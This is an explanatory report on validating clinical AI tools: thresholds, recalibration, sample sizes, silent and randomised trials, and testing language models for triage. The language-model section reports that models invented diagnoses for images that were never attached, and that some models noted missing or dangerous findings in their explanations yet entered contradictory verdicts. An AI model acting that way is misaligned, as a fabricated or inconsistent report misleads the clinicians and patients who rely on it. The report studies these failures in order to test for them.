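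The results also depend on whether the researchers evaluated each patient or each score. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient in Michigan typically had 93 chances to cross the threshold. The table counts a patient as caught if any score before sepsis crossed it. When the team instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct.

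Two features of the study may have made the model look better than it is. First, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Second, clinicians could see the alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert could lead to a patient being counted as a sepsis case and the alert being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version, which suggests that this effect was small, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, which could have had the same effect.

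### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking survives

AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, whereas a flag depends on whether a patient's score exceeds a fixed threshold. If a new hospital's ECG machine lowers every score from the triage tool by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many patients with heart attacks now fall below the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in sick and healthy patients, a shift that cuts sensitivity from 90% to 70% raises specificity from 90% to 98%. The tool then misses 300 of 1,000 heart attacks instead of 100, and the residual risk rises from 1.2% to 3.3%, but staff would mostly notice fewer false alarms.

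Kim, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, report that a model for detecting weak hearts from the Mayo Clinic in the United States had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 86.8% on new Mayo patients. When Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, tested it on adults in two Russian cities, the AUROC was still 0.82, but sensitivity was 26.9% and specificity 97.4%. A threshold set too high for the new population would produce this pattern. Only 0.6% of the Russian participants had the condition, so the sensitivity is presumably based on few cases. The model's accuracy there was 97%, but a model that never flagged anybody would have reached 99.4%.

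The sepsis study shows why copying another hospital's threshold is risky. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%, with no warning on the screen.

Even when sensitivity and specificity carry over perfectly, the residual risk changes with prevalence. If p is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity:

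residual risk = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

For the triage tool, this gives:

| Prevalence of heart attack | Residual risk without chest pain (Se 45%, Sp 90%) | Share of those patients' flags that are correct | Residual risk, whole population (Se 90%, Sp 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 53% | 2.7% |

If sensitivity stays the same, a hospital with twice the prevalence has about twice the residual risk. But sensitivity may change too, so the formula doesn't replace a local test. Hospitals with more heart attacks may see older and sicker patients, and the first sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis.

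### Recalibrating for the local hospital

A hospital can correct a tool's probabilities without retraining the model. Staff run the tool on past patients whose diagnoses they know, then compare the number of heart attacks with the sum of the tool's probabilities. This comparison can reveal errors that AUROC doesn't measure. In *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, a Dutch sepsis score had an AUROC of 0.84 on 440 patients from one hospital, but 163 of them had sepsis, about 1.5 times as many as the score predicted.

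The usual correction works on log-odds, where the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log-odds(corrected) = a + b × log-odds(printed)

The hospital estimates a and b by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients. If the probabilities are all too high or too low in the same way, changing a is enough. If b is below 1, the tool's probabilities were too extreme, and the correction pulls them towards the middle. If only the prevalence differs, the hospital can calculate a directly from the old and new prevalence. Moving from a prevalence of 10% to 5% multiplies everyone's odds by 0.47, so a is −0.75, and a printed probability of 20% becomes 10.6%.

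Staff can then choose a threshold that meets the hospital's limit on residual risk and check it on a separate group of patients. A study from the Heart Center Leipzig, *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, reports a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 77% at the threshold that worked best on its own data. Figures tend to be too high when the same data are used to choose the threshold and to test it. The excess is probably slight with 42,291 pairs of ECGs and heart scans, but it could be several percentage points in a dataset with only 100 heart attacks.

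Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking because it leaves patients in the same order. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for patients without chest pain until the residual risk is 2%. If their scores follow the same bell curves as before, sensitivity would have to rise from 45% to about 93%, and specificity would fall from 90% to about 37%. The tool would flag about 660 of every 1,000 such patients, so it would be simpler to give all of them a troponin test.

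### How a better average can hide worse results

The tool with the best published figures may not be the best one for most patients at a new hospital. Models that do better where they were built usually do better elsewhere too, as Yang and colleagues found for AUROC in their chest X-ray models. But *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can hold on average even when, for most of the patients, the models that did better where they were built do worse elsewhere.

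The team trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed any abnormal finding. It then tested all the models on 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. Across the models, accuracy on images from the original collections and accuracy on the Boston images had a correlation of 0.86.

The next step was to look for Boston images on which this relationship broke down, using a method called OODSelect (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). The method starts with a table that has a row for every model and a column for every image, with a 1 where the model was right and a 0 where it was wrong. The software gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise:

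correlation(accuracy at home, accuracy on the selected images) + λ × (chosen size − total weight)²

The second part keeps the number of selected images close to a target the researchers set in advance. They repeated the search with different targets. With 55,000 images selected, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on data like their training data tended to do worse on the selected images.

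The researchers used separate models to select the images and to measure the correlation, so the reversal isn't specific to a few models. The correlation stayed strongly positive when they selected images at random. When they selected the images that models most often got wrong, it fell close to zero but rarely became negative, so difficult images or random label errors don't explain the reversal. Systematic differences in labelling between the collections might explain it, because a model that had learned one collection's labelling conventions very well would be marked wrong where Boston's conventions differed.

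In MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75% is the size of a group that software assembled afterwards, using the correct answers, to reverse the models' ranking. It is not the share of patients that the best model misdiagnosed. A correlation of −0.60 is also a tendency across many models, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the best one came last. The 6% comes from a collection of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, and the two sets of tissue slides gave 25% and 40%.

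The differences within the group may be small, too. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients:

| | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 750 patients | 570 (76%) | 585 (78%) |
| Other 250 patients | 230 (92%) | 175 (70%) |
| All 1,000 patients | 800 (80%) | 760 (76%) |

Model A performs better overall, although it does worse on three quarters of the patients, by only two percentage points. Many hospitals would still reasonably choose it unless the errors among those 750 patients were much more dangerous.

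A hospital can't run OODSelect on its own tool, because the method needs hundreds of models to compare. But it can separately test the tool on groups of patients that doctors already have reason to worry about. In the X-ray study, the models that were better overall did worse on patients with diseases of the pleura (the lining of the lungs). Yagi and colleagues split their results by ECG abnormality and found that the Boston model's AUROC fell to 0.791 in patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system. Splitting the results by age, sex and race had shown no such weakness.

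The choice of measure also matters when results are split by patient group. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group with unexpectedly poor results, but they compared AUROCs, which can't show whether a threshold is wrong for one group. For the triage tool, a report should give sensitivity and residual risk at the threshold in use, separately for patients with and without chest pain.

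### How many heart attacks a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity figure depends on the number of patients with the disease. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² × Se(1 − Se) / d²

patients who have the disease. For a retrained triage tool with an expected sensitivity of 90%, one in ten patients without chest pain having a heart attack, and one in ten arrivals having no chest pain, this gives:

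| Margin | Atypical heart attacks | Patients without chest pain | All arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 350 | 3,500 |
| ±5 points | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| ±3 points | 380 | 3,800 | 38,000 |

A department that runs the tool on 40 patients a day would need almost a year to see 14,000, and even that may be too few to show that the tool meets the hospital's requirement of 83.5% sensitivity. If the tool flags 126 of 140 atypical attacks (90%), the 95% interval runs from 84% to 94%, just above the requirement. If it flags 125, the lower end of the interval falls below the requirement. A tool whose true sensitivity is 90% would therefore have only about an even chance of passing. For a four-in-five chance, the hospital would need around 230 atypical attacks, or 23,000 arrivals.

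Small tests can also produce impressive results. The ECG meta-analysis includes a study of 100 patients, six of whom had a weak heart, and the model classified every patient correctly. But with only six such cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to about 61%.

A small sample can show that a tool is bad much more easily than it can show that a tool is good. If a small hospital has only ten atypical heart attacks on record and the tool flagged five, the interval for the tool's sensitivity runs from 24% to 76%. That is far too wide to be a useful estimate, but it is enough to reject the tool, because even 76% is below 83.5%.

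If the tool had flagged nine of the ten, the hospital would need more evidence. The quickest way to get it is to search five or ten years of records for atypical heart attacks and run the tool on those patients. Sensitivity is measured only on patients with the disease, so the hospital doesn't need to run the tool on every other patient from those years. It can estimate specificity from a random sample of them. The search will miss the attacks that doctors missed, so the measured sensitivity may still be too high.

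Hospitals that use the same version and threshold can also pool their cases. Fourteen hospitals with ten atypical attacks each would reach 140, but they would need to check how much their results differ before averaging them. Statisticians can also use other data in a less demanding way, by pulling the small group's estimate towards that of similar groups. But this assumes that the groups are similar, and that assumption failed for patients without chest pain.

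Widening a group until it is large enough is often a mistake. Combining patients without chest pain with everybody over 65 would provide plenty of heart attacks, but most would be typical, and the average would again hide how well the tool detects the others. Dividing the data into many groups can also mislead, because among 20 groups in which the tool works equally well, one will on average look significantly different by chance. Before seeing the results, the hospital should name the few groups it has a medical reason to check.

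If none of this yields enough cases, the entry in the safety case should be "not known". Staff should then treat a missing flag as uninformative for patients in that group and order troponin tests as if the tool had not run.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool scores every arriving patient, but clinicians don't see the scores. Researchers record each score and its time, then later compare the score with the final diagnosis. The trial can also reveal technical faults, such as a score that arrives ten minutes after the nurse has gone to the next patient.

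It also tests the tool on the data the tool will receive in use. Cao, Pham and Pham (2026), in *When Oracle Conditioning Misleads Deployment*, describe a model that outlines the heart on ultrasound images and needs to know which phase of the heartbeat an image shows. With the correct phase supplied, its overlap with the reference outline was 0.906, where 1 is a perfect match. With a phase estimated from the image, as in real use, the overlap was 0.264. They built this version as a stress test, and only one of three training runs failed so badly, but the usual evaluation, which supplies the correct phase, would have missed the failure. The triage tool could have a similar problem if researchers compiled the symptoms in its past cases from complete notes, but in use it receives only the two words a nurse types at the desk.

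During the silent trial, the hospital should test troponin in every patient without chest pain, or at least in a random sample, and follow up the rest for 30 days. This avoids repeating the label bias of the old records. Nobody sees the flags, so they can't influence who gets tested, which avoids the circularity in the sepsis study.

A silent trial raises an ethical problem when the hidden tool flags a patient whom a doctor is about to send home. Nobody yet knows whether to trust the flag, and acting on it would mean the trial was no longer silent. One compromise is for a doctor outside the department to review such cases the next day and call back anyone who seems to be in danger. The hospital should agree on this before the trial starts.

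*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of a chest X-ray tool by NHS researchers, who used the findings to choose the tool's settings and prepare the hospital's DCB0160 safety case. Silent trials have no agreed method, though. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites a survey which found that their terms and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance. A hospital reading somebody else's silent trial should check how long it lasted, how many patients had the disease and how the researchers established the diagnoses.

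### What only a randomised trial can show

A silent trial can't show whether the tool helps patients, because nobody acts on its output. The tool's effect depends on whether doctors respond to its flags and whether they trust it when it doesn't flag a patient. A randomised trial selects at random the patients for whom clinicians see the output, so any later difference in outcomes between the groups must come from the tool or from luck. The MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening this way.

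Kim and colleagues describe ARISE, a trial closer to the running case. It tested an AI that reads ECGs in an emergency department for heart attacks with ST elevation. The median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the AI and 96 without it. The two groups compared had only 77 and 68 patients, all from a single centre, and not all patients were analysed in their assigned groups. The trial also looked at the heart attacks that are easiest to see on an ECG. A triage tool could produce the same benefit for those patients and still leave people like the woman in the queue, so a trial of it should separately report the time to treatment for patients without chest pain.

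### Broad external validation or repeated local tests

Researchers disagree about which of these tests should count most. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that a tool's success at one outside hospital is weak evidence that it will work at the next, because patients, equipment and clinical practice differ between hospitals and change over time. They want each hospital to test a tool on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test regularly.

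The sepsis model's results support validating a tool at each new hospital. Its AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth would have poorly predicted its performance in Michigan, and a threshold set at one site would have failed at another. The second version also differs between hospitals because each one tunes it on its own data, so outsiders no longer have a single model to validate.

Marconi and Cabitza argue for external validation on many kinds of data. If a tool stays accurate across different hospitals, regions and periods, that shows it can cope with variety, which a local test can't show. In the ECG study, the Boston and Tokyo models would have looked equally good in each hospital's own test, and only testing at the other hospitals separated them. Broad studies can also gather enough patients from small patient groups. A hospital that sees ten atypical heart attacks a year would need 14 years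 to reach 140, and the developer would have replaced the tool by then.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues take a position between the two. They agree that performance varies with place and time, so no number of successful tests makes a model permanently "validated". But they conclude that researchers should study this variation across many settings, which requires more external validation.

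"Replaced" seems too strong, because the two kinds of test have different uses. A hospital should use broad external results to decide which tools deserve a trial and what to expect in groups too small to test locally. It needs data from its own patients to set the threshold, correct the probabilities and check the data feed. If local and external results conflict, the hospital should consider how many cases each is based on. Flagging nine of ten local heart attacks shouldn't outweigh a result of 45 in 100 elsewhere, but flagging 126 of 140 should make the hospital ask what is different about its patients or its version of the tool.

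### What a study report should contain

Three documents help authors and readers with such studies. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for reports on models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, and Wong and colleagues followed it. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies that compare an AI tool's diagnoses with a reference standard. The triage tool prints a probability and raises a flag, so both apply. Between them, they call for details like these:

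| Subject | Entry in a report on the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Patients | Which hospitals and dates; how many patients had no chest pain, and how many of those had a heart attack |
| Tool | Version, inputs and threshold; who chose the threshold, and on which data |
| Reference standard | How many patients had a troponin test, and how the researchers classified the others |
| Missing data | How often symptoms or ECGs were missing, and what the tool did then |
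| Results | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration with confidence intervals, including for patients without chest pain |
| Openness | Funding and conflicts of interest; whether others can obtain the data and code |

PROBAST+AI (2025) is designed to help readers judge whether a study's results are likely to be biased and whether they apply to the readers' own patients. Its questions cover the participants and data sources, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome and the analysis. For the triage tool, a reader would ask whether the doctors who made the final diagnosis had seen the tool's flag, and whether the researchers had left out patients who went home without a test.

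Complete reporting doesn't make a study good. Researchers could fill in every line of the table for a test that included only ten atypical heart attacks. Readers would at least see how few cases there were and could work out how unreliable the sensitivity figure was.

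## Testing language models that diagnose from a written history

Instead of using a purpose-built tool, a hospital could have the nurse type the woman's history into a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. The nurse would get back a paragraph instead of a score. The FDA published a paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, and European regulators have already cleared at least one language model for diagnosis, Prof. Valmed. In a randomised trial in rheumatology, Prof. Valmed reduced the time needed per case but did not improve accuracy, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

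Some of the earlier checks don't work on a language model. An auditor can count the heart attacks without chest pain among the triage tool's 10,000 records, but a hospital can't inspect the text that a commercial language model learned from. Because the history is free text, one nurse may write "nausea", another may write "feeling sick" and a third may forget the ECG, and each version may get a different answer. Even identical text can get different answers, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. A published test case may also have been in the training text with its diagnosis, so the model may answer correctly only because it memorized the case.

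### Results on written cases

There is substantial evidence that language models can perform well on written cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians in six experiments. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their ordinary resources and 41% for physicians using the older GPT-4.

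The experiment closest to the running case used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The o1 model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the text available at three stages. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and they could rarely tell. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

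| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, where the least information was available, but a list of diagnoses doesn't show which patients can wait. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, because the task was to write a second opinion, not to manage patients in real time. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues call this experiment a proof of concept. The most relevant measure for the woman probably comes from a different experiment, on teaching cases, which measured the share of must-not-miss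 diagnoses that appeared on the list at triage. o1-preview's median was 92%, not significantly higher than the physicians'.

Scores on complete case reports will tend to overstate how well a model will perform at triage. Mass General Brigham's *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues gave 21 models the findings of 29 published cases step by step. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing possible diagnoses.

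### Whether the model had seen the answers

The *New England Journal* publishes its cases with their diagnoses, so o1-preview could have seen the answers in training. To check for this, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared its accuracy on cases published before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its main training text ends. It got 79.8% of the earlier cases right (consistent with 87 of 109) and 73.5% of the later ones (consistent with 25 of 34), and the difference was not significant. With so few later cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about a 10-point rise in accuracy to a 23-point drop. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the model relied on memory, but it can't rule out a sizeable effect.

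Two of the other experiments are more reassuring. One used six cases that researchers had never released, to prevent memorisation. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians with ordinary resources, although with only six cases the difference was not quite statistically significant. The other used emergency department records, which had presumably never been online either, and the model did well on those too.

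### Trials with real patients

The strongest study of real patients is a trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026). It took place in 16 clinics where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see patients without a doctor. The team randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, which checks an officer's notes and raises an alert if something looks wrong. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

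Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed neither a benefit nor harm. Reviewers found the recorded diagnosis appropriate more often in the AI group. Similarly, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to the same clinics, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Improving the recorded diagnosis may not change outcomes much when most patients recover anyway. The trial also provides little evidence about people like the woman, because only 136 of the 9,347 patients were over 55.

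A smaller study let a model take the history itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with Google's AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation in case it became unsafe, but none had to be stopped. Of the 98 patients who then saw a clinician, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% and put it first for 56%. Blinded evaluators rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists similar in quality, but the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

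That study had no control group, and clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnoses the team used to score them.

### Diagnoses from images that did not exist

Purpose-built software usually stops or reports an error when an input is missing, but a language model may carry on without it. In *Hearsay* (2026), Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a mole without attaching an image. Vohra falsely told the models that there was one attachment, and described the patient by age (32 or 65), sex and race (white, Black or brown), or not at all. Vohra ran each of the 13 versions 100 times per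 model and image type, which gave 11,700 responses. The models had to fill in a form but could leave the diagnosis blank.

*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the university's own account, reports that the models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time. The average is misleading because the models behaved so differently. The detailed results imply that about nine in ten of the invented diagnoses came from GPT-5.4, which made one up in roughly half its responses. Claude did so in about 4% of its responses and Gemini in under 1%.

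The models had no image to examine, and the disease they invented depended on the patient described in the request. For 32-year-old Black patients, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 responses about a chest X-ray. Claude gave no diagnosis for a "skin mole" when the request didn't describe the patient, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses for a 65-year-old white man. When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead, Claude declined all 100 times. Both diseases are more common in these groups. Vohra acknowledges that the experiment can't separate bias in the training text from knowledge of how common a disease is, but neither would justify diagnosing cancer without an image.

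In 62 of those 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. A doctor who read the explanation would see this warning, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would put melanoma in the record.

In the running case, the missing item could be an ECG that failed to upload. The Decoder describes an earlier study of missing images in which the invented diagnoses were heavily skewed towards severe disease, including heart attacks with ST elevation. Those diagnoses would cause false alarms, but "normal", another frequent answer, would be more dangerous for the woman.

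### When the familiar answer no longer fits

A model can also receive all the data and ignore the part that should change its answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite label, so that the right answer changed. Four systems that did use the image still kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Another model answered yes whatever the image showed. A medical model given only the questions scored 55.3%, better than two of the systems that had the X-rays.

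The written part of a case can mislead a model in the same way. Mercor (2026), which sells data for training and evaluating AI, paired a history typical of Lyme disease (rural hiking and fatigue) with a photograph of a rash that the company considered an ordinary skin infection. Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor 4.8 both chose the Lyme antibiotic on every run. This was a single case from a vendor's blog, and Mercor's answer is open to dispute because Lyme rashes often lack the well-known bull's-eye pattern. The design is still easy to copy. For example, a tester could add a rising troponin to a textbook history of gastritis and check whether the model still diagnoses gastritis.

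### When patients describe their own symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026). People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

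Some of the errors came from what participants typed. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. In other conversations the model's replies included the right diagnosis, but the participant didn't notice or remember it, as a co-author writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

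A model can misjudge how urgent a case is even when it has a complete history. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, and worse where the danger was less obvious. It sometimes identified the dangerous findings in its explanation but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, Digital Health Insights reports. This resembles the mismatch between Claude's explanations and its diagnosis field.

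### Results for older versions

These results apply to particular model versions, and developers have since released newer ones. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well as o1-preview, but they didn't test this. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Carnegie Mellon experiment, or of the study by Bean and colleagues, using the latest models. The co-author in Business Standard says studies of newer versions in patient triage suggest the same problems remain.

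There is some sign that newer models describe missing images less often, but the two tests that suggest this aren't comparable. The study in The Decoder included Gemini 3 Pro, and Vohra reports that it found models describing absent images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever did so in his own test, but his form gave the models an explicit way to decline. A hospital has to test the exact version it plans to use, with the same instructions and the same form, and repeat the test if any of these change. The model can change even during a study, as when Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had to switch AMIE to a faster one halfway through theirs.

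### A test procedure for the hospital

The hospital should first make the model's output countable, for example by requiring one of two answers, "doctor at once" or "ordinary queue", along with an explanation. It can then run these tests:

| Test | Example for triage | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| New, unpublished cases | The hospital's own patients from after the training cut-off, with troponin results | Sensitivity and residual risk |
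| Atypical presentations | Heart attacks with nausea or breathlessness but no chest pain | Sensitivity in this group alone |
| Paired cases | The same history with a different sex, race or choice of words | Difference in how often the model flags the patient |
| Missing findings | The history without the ECG | Whether the model asks for the ECG, and whether it gives a verdict anyway |
| Contradictory findings | "No chest pain" in the nurse's summary, "tight across the chest" in the patient's own words | Whether the model points out the conflict |
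| Altered familiar cases | Textbook gastritis with a rising troponin | Whether the answer changes |
| Repeated runs | Every history 20 times | How often the answers agree, and how often they are right |

The first test works only if the cases stay private. If staff paste them into a service that may train on its users' text, the next version may be trained on the answers. Developers also keep adjusting models after the main training, so cases from well after the stated cut-off are safer.

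In use, a nurse or patient rarely supplies every fact at once, so the missing-findings test should include conversations. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this. Each conversation opens with only the patient's main complaint. A second language model plays the patient and may use only the facts recorded for that case. If the tested model asks several unrelated questions at once, the simulated patient answers just the first one or two. The hospital could count how often the model asks about chest pain, breathlessness and diabetes before it gives a diagnosis. Real patients may not answer as briefly or truthfully as simulated ones, so some of the final tests need real nurses using the model.

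The explanation and the verdict need separate scores. Suppose the hospital removes the ECG from 50 histories. In 45 of them, the model's explanation includes a request for the ECG, but in 20 of those 45 the verdict is still "ordinary queue". Grading only the explanations would give the model 90%. If the hospital's software acts on the verdict, at least 20 of the 50 patients would join the queue without anyone having looked at their ECG.

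Agreement between runs is useful to measure, but it doesn't show that a model's answer is correct or based on the evidence. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) found in *Conviction Without Evidence* that the stability of a model's verdicts on medical images was independent of whether it relied on the image. Similarly, a model that sends the woman to the ordinary queue on every run is consistent even if that decision is wrong.

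### A paired test on the woman's history

For the paired test, the hospital writes up the woman's history and adds that her ECG was inconclusive. It makes a copy, changing only the words for the patient's sex to "man" and "he", then runs each version 100 times in separate conversations. Suppose the model answers "doctor at once" 62 times for the man and 44 times for the woman.

The difference is 18 percentage points. Its standard error is

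√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.44 × 0.56/100) = 0.069

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 32 points. If the sex made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise only about once in 90 such tests. Smaller gaps are harder to detect. With 100 runs of each version and flag rates near 50%, anything below about 14 points could easily be chance, and the hospital would need nearly 1,600 runs of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 5 points.

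The hospital should also check how much the answer changes with wording that shouldn't matter. If replacing "nausea" with "feeling sick" moves the flag rate by 15 points, the model is unstable in general, and the 18-point difference is weaker evidence of an effect of sex. Vohra made this comparison and found that changing the patient's description shifted the diagnoses 3 to 14 times as much as rephrasing the request did.

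Running the model more times on this one history can't show whether the gap appears in others. To find out, the hospital needs many different histories, each in both versions, and should treat each pair as one observation. McCalla, Li and colleagues wrote 1,152 matched cases for a study of this kind, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. If the gap averaged 6 points across 40 pairs, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 1 to 11 points, well below the 18-point gap in the woman's case.

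A real difference between the model's answers for men and women can be correct, since sex affects the probability of a heart attack. Suppose the hospital's records show that 12% of men and 8% of women with this history were having one. A model that reported those two probabilities would be right. But both figures are far above the 2% that the hospital accepts among unflagged patients, so both patients should see a doctor at once. The model fails to flag the woman in 56 runs out of 100 and the man in 38.

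If it had flagged each of them 44 times, it would have passed the paired test but performed worse overall. ChatGPT Health seems to be a real example of this. The news report *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study* says that changing the patient's race or sex made no significant difference to its advice, but that it still underestimated half of the emergencies.

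Running the model several times per patient wouldn't solve the problem either. If the runs are independent, taking the majority of five answers lowers the woman's chance of being flagged from 44% to 39%. Flagging her if at least one of the five runs flags her raises that chance to 94%. But if the model flags each healthy patient in 10% of runs, this rule would send 41% of healthy patients to a doctor immediately.

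## Flagging an unreliable output for the patient at hand

Every test described so far gives a rate for a group of patients. When the woman reaches the triage desk, the nurse wants to know whether the tool's output for her is wrong, before anyone knows her diagnosis. Cheuy, Na and colleagues write in a Stanford policy brief that hospitals use many radiology tools with limited monitoring, so clinicians have to decide for themselves which outputs are reliable. Failure detection is meant to help them by estimating, without the diagnosis, how doubtful each output is.

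Misses are hard to pick out because they are rare. Only 100 of the triage tool's 8,200 unflagged patients were having a heart attack. If a warning signal caught 80 of those misses and wrongly warned about 20% of the correct outputs, it would produce 1,700 warnings, and only 1 in 21 would be for a real miss.

Researchers often score such signals with an AUROC that compares outputs instead of patients. This AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, however accurate the model's diagnoses are.

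### Four warning signals

The simplest signal is the distance between a patient's score and the threshold, called the margin. Suppose the triage tool's scores run from 0 to 1 and it flags everyone above 0.5. For a score p and a threshold t, the margin is

margin = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[t/(1 − t)]

A patient who scores 0.45 has a margin of −0.20, so a small change could have led to a flag. A score of 0.08 gives a margin of −2.44, and that output looks much more reliable.

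Disagreement among models is another sign that an output may be unreliable. The developer can train, say, five models with different designs or on different samples of patients, and count how many agree with the tool. Software can also rerun one model on slightly altered inputs, such as a mirrored X-ray or an ECG tracing shifted by a fraction of a second, and compare the scores with the original. If such a harmless change moves a score from 0.45 to 0.60, the output is fragile.

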